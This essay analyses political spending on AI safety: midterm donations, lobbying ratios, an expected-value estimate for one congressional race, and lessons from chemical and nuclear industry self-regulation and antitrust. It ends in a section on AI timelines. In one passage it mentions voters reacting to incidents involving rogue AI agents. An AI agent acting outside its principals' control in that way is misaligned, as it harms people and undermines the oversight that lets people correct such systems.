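Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they may fund super PACs. Campaigns usually prefer direct gifts. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist quoted in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, says candidates control how their campaigns spend these gifts, while an outside group can embarrass the candidate it is trying to help. Transformer covers AI politics, and its main donor is Coefficient Giving.

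Because of the limits, direct gifts add up slowly. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 and OpenAI's more than $300,000. Super PACs had spent about $25 million on races in which AI was the deciding issue, about 20 times what the two groups of employees had given combined.

### Lobbying in 2025

Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that had sponsored SB 1047, spent $310,000. This ratio of about 340 to 1 exaggerates the industry's advantage on AI safety, because the companies also lobby on tax, competition, privacy and other issues. Other safety groups also lobby, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

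OpenAI is a fairer comparison because nearly everything it wants from the federal government concerns AI. It spent $2.99 million, up from $260,000 in 2023 and almost ten times the Action Fund's total. Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train most frontier models, spent $4.95 million, seven times as much as in 2024. The Trump administration loosened controls on Nvidia's exports to China. The company's lobbying may have contributed, but the administration had its own reasons for wanting the sales.

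By Kang's estimate, $310,000 would raise one policy's chance of enactment by at most about 0.12 percentage points. A safety group can do better than that if it reaches legislators who have heard only from companies, though we can't tell how much better from the ratio alone. This is the best argument for adding money where the total is so small.

### Counting the midterm money

Safety donors outspent the industry in the 2026 midterm elections. Published totals differ because they count different things. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that donors' gifts, super PACs' receipts and election spending are the same money at three stages, so adding them could count the same dollar three times.

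Curi's $48 million figure, published on 14 October, covers safety groups and individual donors. It includes gifts from AI researchers as well as Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4).

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts $44.4 million on the safety side up to 6 November. This covers only independent expenditures, which are made for or against candidates by groups outside the campaigns' control. It leaves out gifts to candidates but includes three more weeks of advertising, and it combines groups worried about catastrophe with populists who mainly object to the power of AI companies. The two totals are close, but they overlap heavily and neither contains all of the other.

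Gage took the figures from Transformer's tracker, which uses federal filings by a selected list of committees (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), also in Transformer, put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million by mid-October. Gage's later total for the whole industry side is slightly lower, even though Leading the Future had kept spending, so the two figures must come from somewhat different records. The tracker also showed only $3.2 million for one Senate candidate, while press reports put the network's support for that candidate at $4.8 million.

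Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that White's tracker gives a higher combined total for both sides.

| Count | Safety side | Industry side | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi, 14 October | $48 million | Not counted | Groups and individual donors |
| Hashim and Irwin, 16 October | Not counted | $28.4 million | Leading the Future and its affiliates |
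| Gage, 6 November | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs |
| Stan, 5 November | $79 million for both sides | | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

The industry had more money than it used. Leading the Future finished with over $20 million in the bank. Meta also had $65 million in two committees that had barely begun to spend, according to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's committees work on state races, so the federal totals don't include them. Unspent money may still deter candidates who know about it.

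Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than $180 million. This counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits, including unspent money and money from Anthropic. It therefore cannot be used as the industry's total in a comparison with safety donors.

Most of the safety side's early spending came from Public First, a network with one super PAC for each party and a 501(c)(4), Public First Action. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, and Sledge reports that it barred the group from spending the money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect if the recipient has other donors, because the restricted gift can pay for lobbying and free the other donors' money for campaigns.

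### The estimate for Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, announced a run for Congress in October 2025. The same day, Eric Neyman, who has written about political giving for several years, published an estimate of what donations to the campaign would achieve. The seat was safely Democratic, so the party's primary in June would decide the race. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning.

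An extra dollar matters only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%. A rough version of the calculation assumes that the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance that it is below one point is 1 in 30. Multiplying by a two-thirds chance that Bores is one of the top two, and by one-half because he might be the one narrowly ahead, gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A simulation of the candidates' vote shares raised this to 1.45%. In a primary with 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, which brings the figure to 1.6%.

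Neyman assumed that a campaign usually gains one vote in a primary for every $100 it spends, and tripled this to $300 because the city was expensive and the race well funded. Gaining 1,000 votes would then cost $300,000. Early money is worth more because it attracts endorsements, so Neyman multiplied the value of donations by 2.5 on the first day and by 2 for the rest of 2025. Neyman then subtracted 10% in case successful fundraising provoked the industry's super PAC.

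**Cost of one percentage point = $300,000 ÷ (1.6 × early multiplier × 0.9)**

This comes to about $83,000 on the first day and $104,000 later in 2025, which Neyman rounded to $85,000 and $105,000. Gifts were capped at $7,000, so one point on the first day would have required 12 people to give the maximum.

The second half of the estimate is the value of the seat. Neyman guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of this difference, and Bores might make Congress 2% better. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in the chance of catastrophe of 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000.

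At the first-day price, $1 million would therefore have lowered the risk by about one chance in 42,500. If the total risk were 10%, this would fall between the two invented grants from earlier, the company grant at one in 25,000 and the government grant at one in 50,000. The first half of Neyman's calculation uses some election data, but the second half is almost all judgement. One reader, who wanted a ban on frontier development, noticed that Bores had called the pro-safety position "the pro-innovation position" and wondered whether he would resist a ban more than an average Democrat. For a donor who wants a ban, the last factor in the calculation could therefore be positive or negative.

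### Dickens's check, and the result

In *Epistemic Spot Check* (November 2025), Michael Dickens rebuilt the first half of the model, replacing most of the single figures with ranges, and found its structure reasonable. Neyman had estimated a 50% chance that a point on the first day cost between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens's equivalent range, for money given later in 2025, was $36,000 to $380,000.

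Most of the extra width in the range came from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. Fifteen minutes of searching turned up one study that put it at $145 in the 1990s, and an experiment with campaign mail that implied an implausibly low cost. Dickens also thought the 10% deduction for provoking the super PAC was too small, but had no evidence for a better number. The check covered only the election result. Dickens noted that a full estimate would also need to model how a representative affects legislation and how the legislation affects the risk.

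Bores lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher. An event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so his defeat is weak evidence about whether the 20% was right. The spending figures are more informative. When Neyman estimated how the super PAC would react, he mostly assumed that it would add about $300,000, or $2 million if early fundraising drew it in. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

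That total is more than $250 per voter, if turnout matched the usual 90,000. At $300 a vote, Public First's share would have bought 50,000 votes, more than half of those cast. The price of a vote must therefore have risen steeply as spending grew, so a donor who gave late got far fewer votes per dollar than the model implied.

Electing Bores would also have achieved less than it seemed, because its value depended on how he differed from whoever would win instead. Hashim and Irwin report that Lasher, who won, campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If Lasher would have taken this position anyway, electing Bores would mainly have added technical knowledge and a stronger personal commitment. If Lasher took it because the campaign made AI safety popular, the donations to Bores achieved something even though he lost.

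### Are political gifts five times as good?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs are roughly "5x as impactful" as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The post that made the figure widely known did not explain how he reached it. Its writer had not verified the figure or spoken to Stein-Perlman, but thought it could be true, depending on timing, how close a race is and which opportunities he had in mind.

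Those opportunities are mostly private. Neyman, who wrote the post Stein-Perlman was commenting on, also says that many political opportunities are too sensitive to describe. There are honest reasons for this, since a candidate may not want opponents to know where help is coming from. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Comparing these opportunities with "the best" 501(c)(4) groups also requires estimating what lobbying achieves, which is at least as uncertain as the value of a seat.

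The figure is believable if it describes a few close races where a small early gift can attract endorsements. It is much less believable for a super PAC's last million dollars in a race like the one Bores lost. It also predates most of the safety side's midterm spending, and the best opportunities probably get funded first. A donor who trusts Stein-Perlman's judgement has some reason to ask for advice on a particular race, but the published figure alone is too weak to justify moving a whole budget from lobbying to elections.

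### Reading the midterm results

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, spent against ten general-election candidates between them, including Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed. All ten lost.

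These records reflect the parties' fortunes more than the effect of AI money. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress. Nine of the ten defeated targets were Republicans. A swing to the Democrats could explain those nine defeats, but not that of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

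Larger spenders had similar results. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) reports that WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, backed winners with 100% of its general-election money, compared with 3% for its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC. Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026) cites a report that the president's super PAC spent $471 million but suffered landslide losses. The roughly thirtyfold gap between WinSenate and SLF PAC is not evidence that Democratic groups' advertisements were 30 times better.

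A high win rate can also come from backing candidates who were already likely to win. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups made similar choices. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes early primaries in which Leading the Future's Republican arm spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on candidates who won easily. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

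Giving to a likely winner can make sense as a way to gain access, since the new member may remember who helped, but it rarely changes the candidate's chance of winning. A fair test of whether donations affect election results would compare each result with a forecast made before the donations, and no published tally does this.

Voters also did not necessarily know that they were choosing between views on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network backed both candidates. A member elected on such messages has no mandate to vote either way on AI.

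The evidence on deterrence is more encouraging for safety advocates. Leading the Future opposed Bores as a warning to other candidates, but the winner of that race also favours regulation. By October the group was spending $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which seems at odds with its original aim. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested, and that some of the largest donors among them had given to Bores and groups backing him. In this case, pressure inside a company limited the industry's election spending more than a rival advertisement could have.

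Hashim and Irwin give the main credit to voters, who wanted regulation after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. This seems right, and it limits how much credit donors can claim. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Some of these voters were worried about electricity bills and may care little about the catastrophes that concern safety donors.

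Electing a supporter is only one step towards passing a law. Wiener will be one of 435 members of the House. A bill also needs committee time and usually 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto it. Votes in the new Congress will provide the first real evidence of what the safety side's spending bought, though some of the members it helped would have voted the same way without it.

### The backlash against safety donors

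Political spending on AI safety has given opponents something to attack. When Public First backed Bores, rivals accused him of serving billionaires. Curi reports that Trump's allies have begun a campaign against Anthropic and against safety advocates connected with effective altruism. Some Democrats object that Guardrails Alliance's attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate.

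Secrecy makes the accusations harder to answer. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First for routing money through a nonprofit that need not name its donors, while Leading the Future discloses who funds its super PAC. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit of the same kind, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. But a movement that asks AI companies to publish their risks is more open to the charge of hypocrisy. Citation Needed also mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would help its business.

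A donor can reduce some of these problems by giving openly and in smaller amounts, but it is harder to avoid becoming tied to one party. Public First set out to support both parties, yet by July about three-quarters of its spending had gone to support Democrats, largely because of the fight over Bores. In November, most of the Republicans it supported lost. Its allies in the new Congress will be mainly Democrats, while a Republican president still controls the agencies that would have to enforce any federal law.

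## How voluntary rules and government rules affect each other

Safety advocates' new allies in Congress could change what AI companies do even if none of their bills passes, because a company that expects a law has a reason to regulate itself first. The term *X* in the expected-value formula covers such effects, where work on one route helps or hinders the other. Companies' self-regulation may convince legislators that a law is unnecessary, or give them rules to copy. If no law follows, companies that took precautions may fall behind those that didn't.

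### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Most trade associations don't police their members. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that they policed members only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain such behaviour with a model in which citizens find it costly to enter politics. A simple version goes as follows. A law would set a safeguard at level *L*, while the company has voluntarily adopted a lower level, *z*. The public values these at *G*(*L*) and *G*(*z*), and a campaign for the law costs *F*. If a campaign is sure to succeed, citizens will start one only when

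***G*(*L*) − *G*(*z*) > *F***

The company can therefore prevent the campaign by raising *z* until the two sides are equal, and it has no reason to go further. Suppose a law on factory emissions would be worth $60 million to the neighbours and a campaign would cost them $15 million. A voluntary cut worth $45 million to them is enough to prevent the campaign, because a successful campaign would also leave them with $45 million after costs. The company saves the cost of the further cuts the law would have required and avoids a political fight.

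The model has some empirical support. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat indirectly, by membership of conservation groups, but places with many members may also have greener managers and customers.

An activist who accepts the model should invest in the ability to campaign for laws. If better organisation cuts the cost of a campaign to $10 million, the company has to offer $50 million, even though nobody has campaigned. A funder who judged a lobbying group only by the bills it helped pass would miss this benefit.

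But the threat has to be credible. If a campaign has only a 50% chance of success, a voluntary cut worth $30 million is enough to prevent it. If the chance is 25% or less, the company doesn't need to cut anything, because the neighbours would expect to gain no more than the campaign costs. This could explain why modest lobbying for an unlikely federal AI law produces little voluntary restraint, while a bill that might pass changes companies' behaviour well before the vote.

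The neighbours' bargain also depends on the company keeping its side. A factory that has installed new equipment will probably keep using it, but a written promise is easier to drop once the campaigners have disbanded. If there is an even chance that the company will drop it, a promise worth $45 million if kept is worth $22.5 million on average, and the neighbours should campaign. AI safety frameworks are more like the written promise, so activists who accept one in place of a law need to stay organised.

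### Whether to press the company or the regulator

Activists can also threaten a company's sales. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how a company, an activist and a regulator respond to one another. The company can adopt permanent self-regulation at any moment, the activist can start or end a costly boycott, and the regulator can impose a rule. Self-regulation saves the government administrative costs, but the possibility of it causes delay because each side may wait, hoping another will act.

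Their most surprising result is that boycotts and similar campaigns help activists when no regulator is active, but harm them when one is. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the company saves *c* for each month it does nothing, and loses *b* a month to a boycott. The regulator has a probability *h* of acting each month, and a government rule would cost the company *D* more than self-regulation. Waiting another month pays only if

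***c* > *b* + *hD***

With *c* at $10 million and *D* at $100 million, a regulator has to create a 10% monthly risk of a rule before the company will stop waiting. If a boycott costs the company $4 million a month, a 6% risk is enough. A regulator who wants to avoid writing a rule can therefore do less, and the activists' effort partly replaces government pressure. With no regulator, *h* is zero and the boycott is the only pressure on the company.

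For AI, this favours campaigns aimed at companies where no agency is likely to act, as with most catastrophic risks at the US federal level. In California and the European Union, where officials have powers over frontier developers, activists may do better to press officials to use those powers. However, the model assumes that the regulator already understands the problem. A public campaign can also inform officials and embarrass them into acting, which would raise *h*.

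The choice of company matters too. In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), Egorov and Harstad contrast two campaigns. In 1995 Greenpeace organised a boycott to stop Shell sinking Brent Spar, an old oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Drivers could easily fill up elsewhere, and sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point. The campaign succeeded even though governments had supported Shell's plan. Nestlé had a dominant position, and a boycott over its marketing of infant formula lasted more than a decade with little success, until regulators in many countries stepped in.

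Frontier AI seems similar to the Nestlé case in having few suppliers, but consumer AI is more like petrol in how easily customers can switch, since a chatbot subscriber can do so in minutes. The harder problem for activists is choosing which competitor to recommend. Someone who thinks all frontier developers are reckless has no acceptable option, and a boycott of the company with the most visible safety promises could benefit one that made none.

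### When self-regulation weakens the case for a law

Companies can benefit from voluntary rules even if nobody who has studied the rules closely is satisfied with them. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments that tested how voluntary environmental programmes affected demand for laws among voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

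The experiments measured what people wanted, which is several steps away from whether a legislature acts. They also concerned the environment, where people may be more willing to accept partial progress than with a risk of extinction. Still, the finding about full participation is a problem for AI safety advocates, who have tried to get every leading developer to sign the same commitments. A complete list of signatures would reassure legislators most, and the finding suggests that at least one developer must conspicuously refuse to sign for demand for a law to continue.

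Outsiders cannot easily tell whether voluntary rules have displaced a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, shows that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible, in which case the agreements have not displaced a law. The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 fit this explanation at least as well as displacement, since Congress was not close to passing a frontier AI law. The companies' frameworks also did not stop California from passing SB 53.

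The invented example from earlier shows how large the effect would have to be. The law would remove 2% of total risk if it passed, after allowing for weak enforcement and delay. The company grant removes an expected 0.04%, given a 10% chance that the safeguard is adopted. If adoption made the law 10 percentage points less likely to pass, the company grant would reduce risk no more than the government grant. If adoption made the law 20 points less likely to pass, the company grant would not reduce risk at all. One technical safeguard at one company is unlikely to have so large an effect, but an industry-wide pledge that politicians can announce at a summit might. A funder should therefore worry about this mainly with well-publicised agreements.

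Companies could reduce the problem by asking for a law when they announce a voluntary measure. Advocates who help write the measure can agree to praise it publicly only if the company asks for a law.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main US chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Polls had shown that the public blamed the whole industry for such accidents. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Members had to work on reducing their waste, for instance, but could choose how much to reduce and how. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association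 could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity, to compare each facility with others of its size and sector. Large companies with well-known brands were more likely to have joined, perhaps because they had reputations to protect. Companies that polluted more than their competitors were also more likely to have joined.

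Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some tests they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a trade association could have claimed a great success by reporting only its members' progress. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

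They attribute the disappointing result to opportunism. A company could use membership to look responsible without spending the money to be responsible, because outsiders couldn't tell the difference. AI safety frameworks carry the same risk, particularly where a company's own staff decide whether it has complied.

Responsible Care later improved. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry at first resisted the findings, then added third-party checks and a system for disciplining members. Later research by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that participants had become more likely to use management systems that reduce toxic chemicals. A weak voluntary scheme can therefore improve if somebody measures and publishes its results. For an AI funder, such a study may be a cheap way to raise *k*, the chance that companies keep a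 safeguard.

### Why nuclear operators did better

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect each plant and give it a confidential grade. They report to the utility's chief executive, who then faces pressure from other chief executives. Poor results can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes a surprising transformation in safety under this system. The book's title refers to the reason for the transformation, which was that an accident at one plant could have ruined all the operators.

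INPO, often cited as proof that an industry can regulate itself, has always worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists further advantages that other industries lack: utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to keep from each other. Safety also saved utilities money. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

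These advantages are now weakening. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups that compete on new designs. An adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the government would oversee small reactors. In this case, companies are slower to adopt voluntary rules because the government has not settled its own.

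The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has justified a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Successful self-regulation can therefore give a government a reason to regulate less, and the US government is doing so just as companies outside the voluntary system enter the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered an offshore oil equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

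### Scientists and companies that acted before governments

Attempts to limit a new technology before it causes a disaster are rarer, and closer to what AI safety advocates want. Six such attempts are worth comparing. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold research that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The other four are later efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, companies that make DNA to order, and people working on nanotechnology.

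Szilard and the Asilomar scientists were the most successful. The danger seemed real to the people who had to act, because of the war in Szilard's case and worrying experimental results in the case of Asilomar. Their fields were small enough for a few people to contact most of those who mattered. Gatekeepers also helped. The National Academy of Sciences and the journals set up a system to hold back sensitive physics papers, and journals supported a moratorium before Asilomar. Neither effort needed unanimity. Enrico Fermi only reluctantly agreed to keep one of his results secret, and James Watson voted against the Asilomar recommendations.

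Fear of regulation was a strong motive at Asilomar but not for Szilard. It may also have encouraged DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Four companies controlled 80% of that market, and large pharmaceutical customers pressed them to screen. The nanotechnology effort, which failed, lacked a danger that people could easily picture.

Six cases are too few to establish what causes success, especially since four come from biology. But they are consistent with the evidence from chemicals and nuclear power on several points, which the table compares with frontier AI.

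| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A danger everyone in the industry takes seriously** | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after Bhopal | Partly; serious incidents, but no disaster on that scale |
| **Few companies** | Yes, 26 members in 2015 | No | Yes at the frontier, with more companies close behind |
| **A credible threat from government** | Yes | Partly | Growing in some states, uncertain in Congress |
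| **Inspection by someone other than the company** | Yes | No | Sometimes, usually by invitation |
| **A penalty for ignoring the rules** | Yes, through the regulator and insurers | None used | Weak |
| **Little competition** | Yes | No | No |

The AI industry compares best on the number of companies and worst on competition. Ellis's point about secrets also applies, because a developer's training methods are among its most valuable assets. An INPO-style team with engineers on loan from competitors would learn what no developer wants its competitors to know. Independent evaluators could replace those engineers, but a developer would then feel less pressure from its peers.

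Pressure from customers is a more promising substitute for some of what is missing. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy a lot of AI, and they could insist on outside tests, as the pharmaceutical companies insisted on screening. A campaign aimed at a few such buyers might achieve more than one aimed at millions of chatbot users.

Insurers could also inspect AI developers and impose penalties, as they do with nuclear plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to monitor them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea. He does not expect the market to produce such an insurer unaided, so he wants a law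 that requires developers to buy this cover and stops them from using an insurer owned by a single developer. Even with such a law, no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most people.

### Voluntary practice as the first draft of a law

Governments often adopt rules that private groups have already tried. After Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health made the scientists' recommendations a condition of research funding. In 1946 Congress turned the physicists' wartime secrecy into law. SB 53 similarly made developers' safety frameworks a legal requirement. Copying existing rules saves legislators time, and a company can't easily call a rule unworkable when its competitors already follow it.

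Voluntary rules can become law, so work on AI companies can be useful even if the first company to adopt a rule later abandons it. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, but California law now requires published frameworks, an idea Anthropic helped to establish. If staff at one developer design a good test or reporting system, it may become a rule for all developers. Staff can help most with practices that legislators want but cannot yet describe, such as how an outside auditor should examine a model without exposing its weights to theft. California's legislators might have found it harder to drop outside audits from SB 53 if several developers had already been paying for them.

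Copying voluntary rules into law also has drawbacks. A voluntary rule reflects what companies were willing to accept, and legislators may treat it as the most they can reasonably demand. Governments can even ask for less than companies have already accepted. After DNA-synthesis companies had agreed on screening standards, the US health department published guidance weaker than either of the industry's two standards.

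Companies may also write weaker rules once they know the state will enforce them, since vague rules are easier to defend, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project showed. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and no evidence has emerged that the law played a part, but any company's lawyers would now examine such a promise more closely. A law can avoid this weakening by setting a minimum that every framework must contain. Without one, careful companies may promise less than they used to.

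### When only careful companies slow down

Suppose researchers discover a safeguard that works but takes months to apply. If adoption is voluntary, the developers that worry most about safety will use it and release their next model later. Their competitors will release theirs sooner, earn more, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research. The safeguard makes the careful developers' systems safer, but also raises the chance that a careless developer will be in the lead when AI becomes dangerous.

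Whether this makes the world less safe depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers are equally likely to build the first extremely dangerous system. The chance of catastrophe is 4% if the careful one is first and 10% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 7%. The safeguard lowers the careful developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to 3%, but the delay cuts its chance of being first from 50% to 40%, and the overall risk rises to 7.2%. With these figures, the safeguard is worth adopting only if it reduces the careful developer's chance of being first by less than about 7 percentage points.

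A law requiring both developers to use the safeguard would remove this problem. If it cut each developer's risk by a quarter and slowed them equally, the overall risk would fall to 5.25%. A national law would remove the problem only among the developers it covered, and could let a careless developer abroad take the lead in the same way.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that safety slows a company down very much, since many safeguards are only a small burden. The leading developers have adopted voluntary measures very unevenly, as the scores for the White House commitments showed, yet their models have remained close in capability. So far, there is much better evidence that adoption is uneven than that it decides who leads. But caution has sometimes hurt companies. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use led to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which can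 lose it business to a more accommodating competitor.

The argument strengthens the case for imposing burdensome safeguards, such as a long delay before each release, through a law or an agreement among all the leading developers. Safety research can still help without regulation, because it can make a safeguard less burdensome, which reduces the delay and lets less careful companies adopt it as well. The argument therefore goes too far when it is used, as it sometimes is, against funding safety research on the ground that research without regulation burdens only conscientious companies.

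### Asking the government to slow everyone down

Employees of AI companies made that case themselves in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Staff pressure had ended Google's work on Project Maven, but these employees directed theirs at the government, so they didn't have to persuade their own managers to fall behind competitors.

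In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. Government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

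Nine months earlier, Anthropic had said it could not commit on its own to the measures it recommended for the whole industry. The proposals follow from that position, since a law would bind its competitors too. They are also what one would expect from a company hoping that moderate rules would prevent harsher ones. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the November plan as "regulatory capture".

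Motives are hard to judge from outside, but the details of the plan give some evidence. The waiting period would most disadvantage whichever developer had the strongest model, so it would be an odd way for a leading developer to protect itself. Sacks's charge is more plausible for compulsory testing and resident evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. Legislators can adopt the waiting period and write the testing rules with help from people who don't work for a developer.

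Companies might try to slow down together without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes this risky. US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

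The subscribers may struggle to prove their claim. Executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed to act on it, and US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. An actual pact to delay models would be much easier to challenge in court. Asking the government to act, as Amodei and the letter's signatories did, is therefore legally safer.

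It also weakens self-regulation in general. An industry body needs to penalise members who cheat, but the Tuck School of Business article notes that penalties imposed by competitors may themselves break antitrust law. INPO could leave the hardest cases to a federal regulator. The Frontier Model Forum has no such regulator to turn to, so it takes far less legal risk by sharing methods for testing models than by punishing a member for releasing a model.

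Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense, because companies can exchange information about a dangerous flaw with little legal risk but would probably need official approval for a joint limit on training. Most of the antitrust experts who replied to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which agreements the government would challenge, but private customers could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. Companies that wanted firm protection for a joint slowdown would therefore still need a law from Congress.

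## How the time left and the political climate change the answer

Congress usually takes years to pass a law on a contested subject, and a law that takes effect after AI has become dangerous removes no risk. In the invented example, a national law had a 50% chance of being in time. The right figure depends on how soon AI will have transformative effects and how fast politicians are willing to act.

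### The argument from short timelines

In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c, compared a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2030 with one where it arrives later. AGI means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

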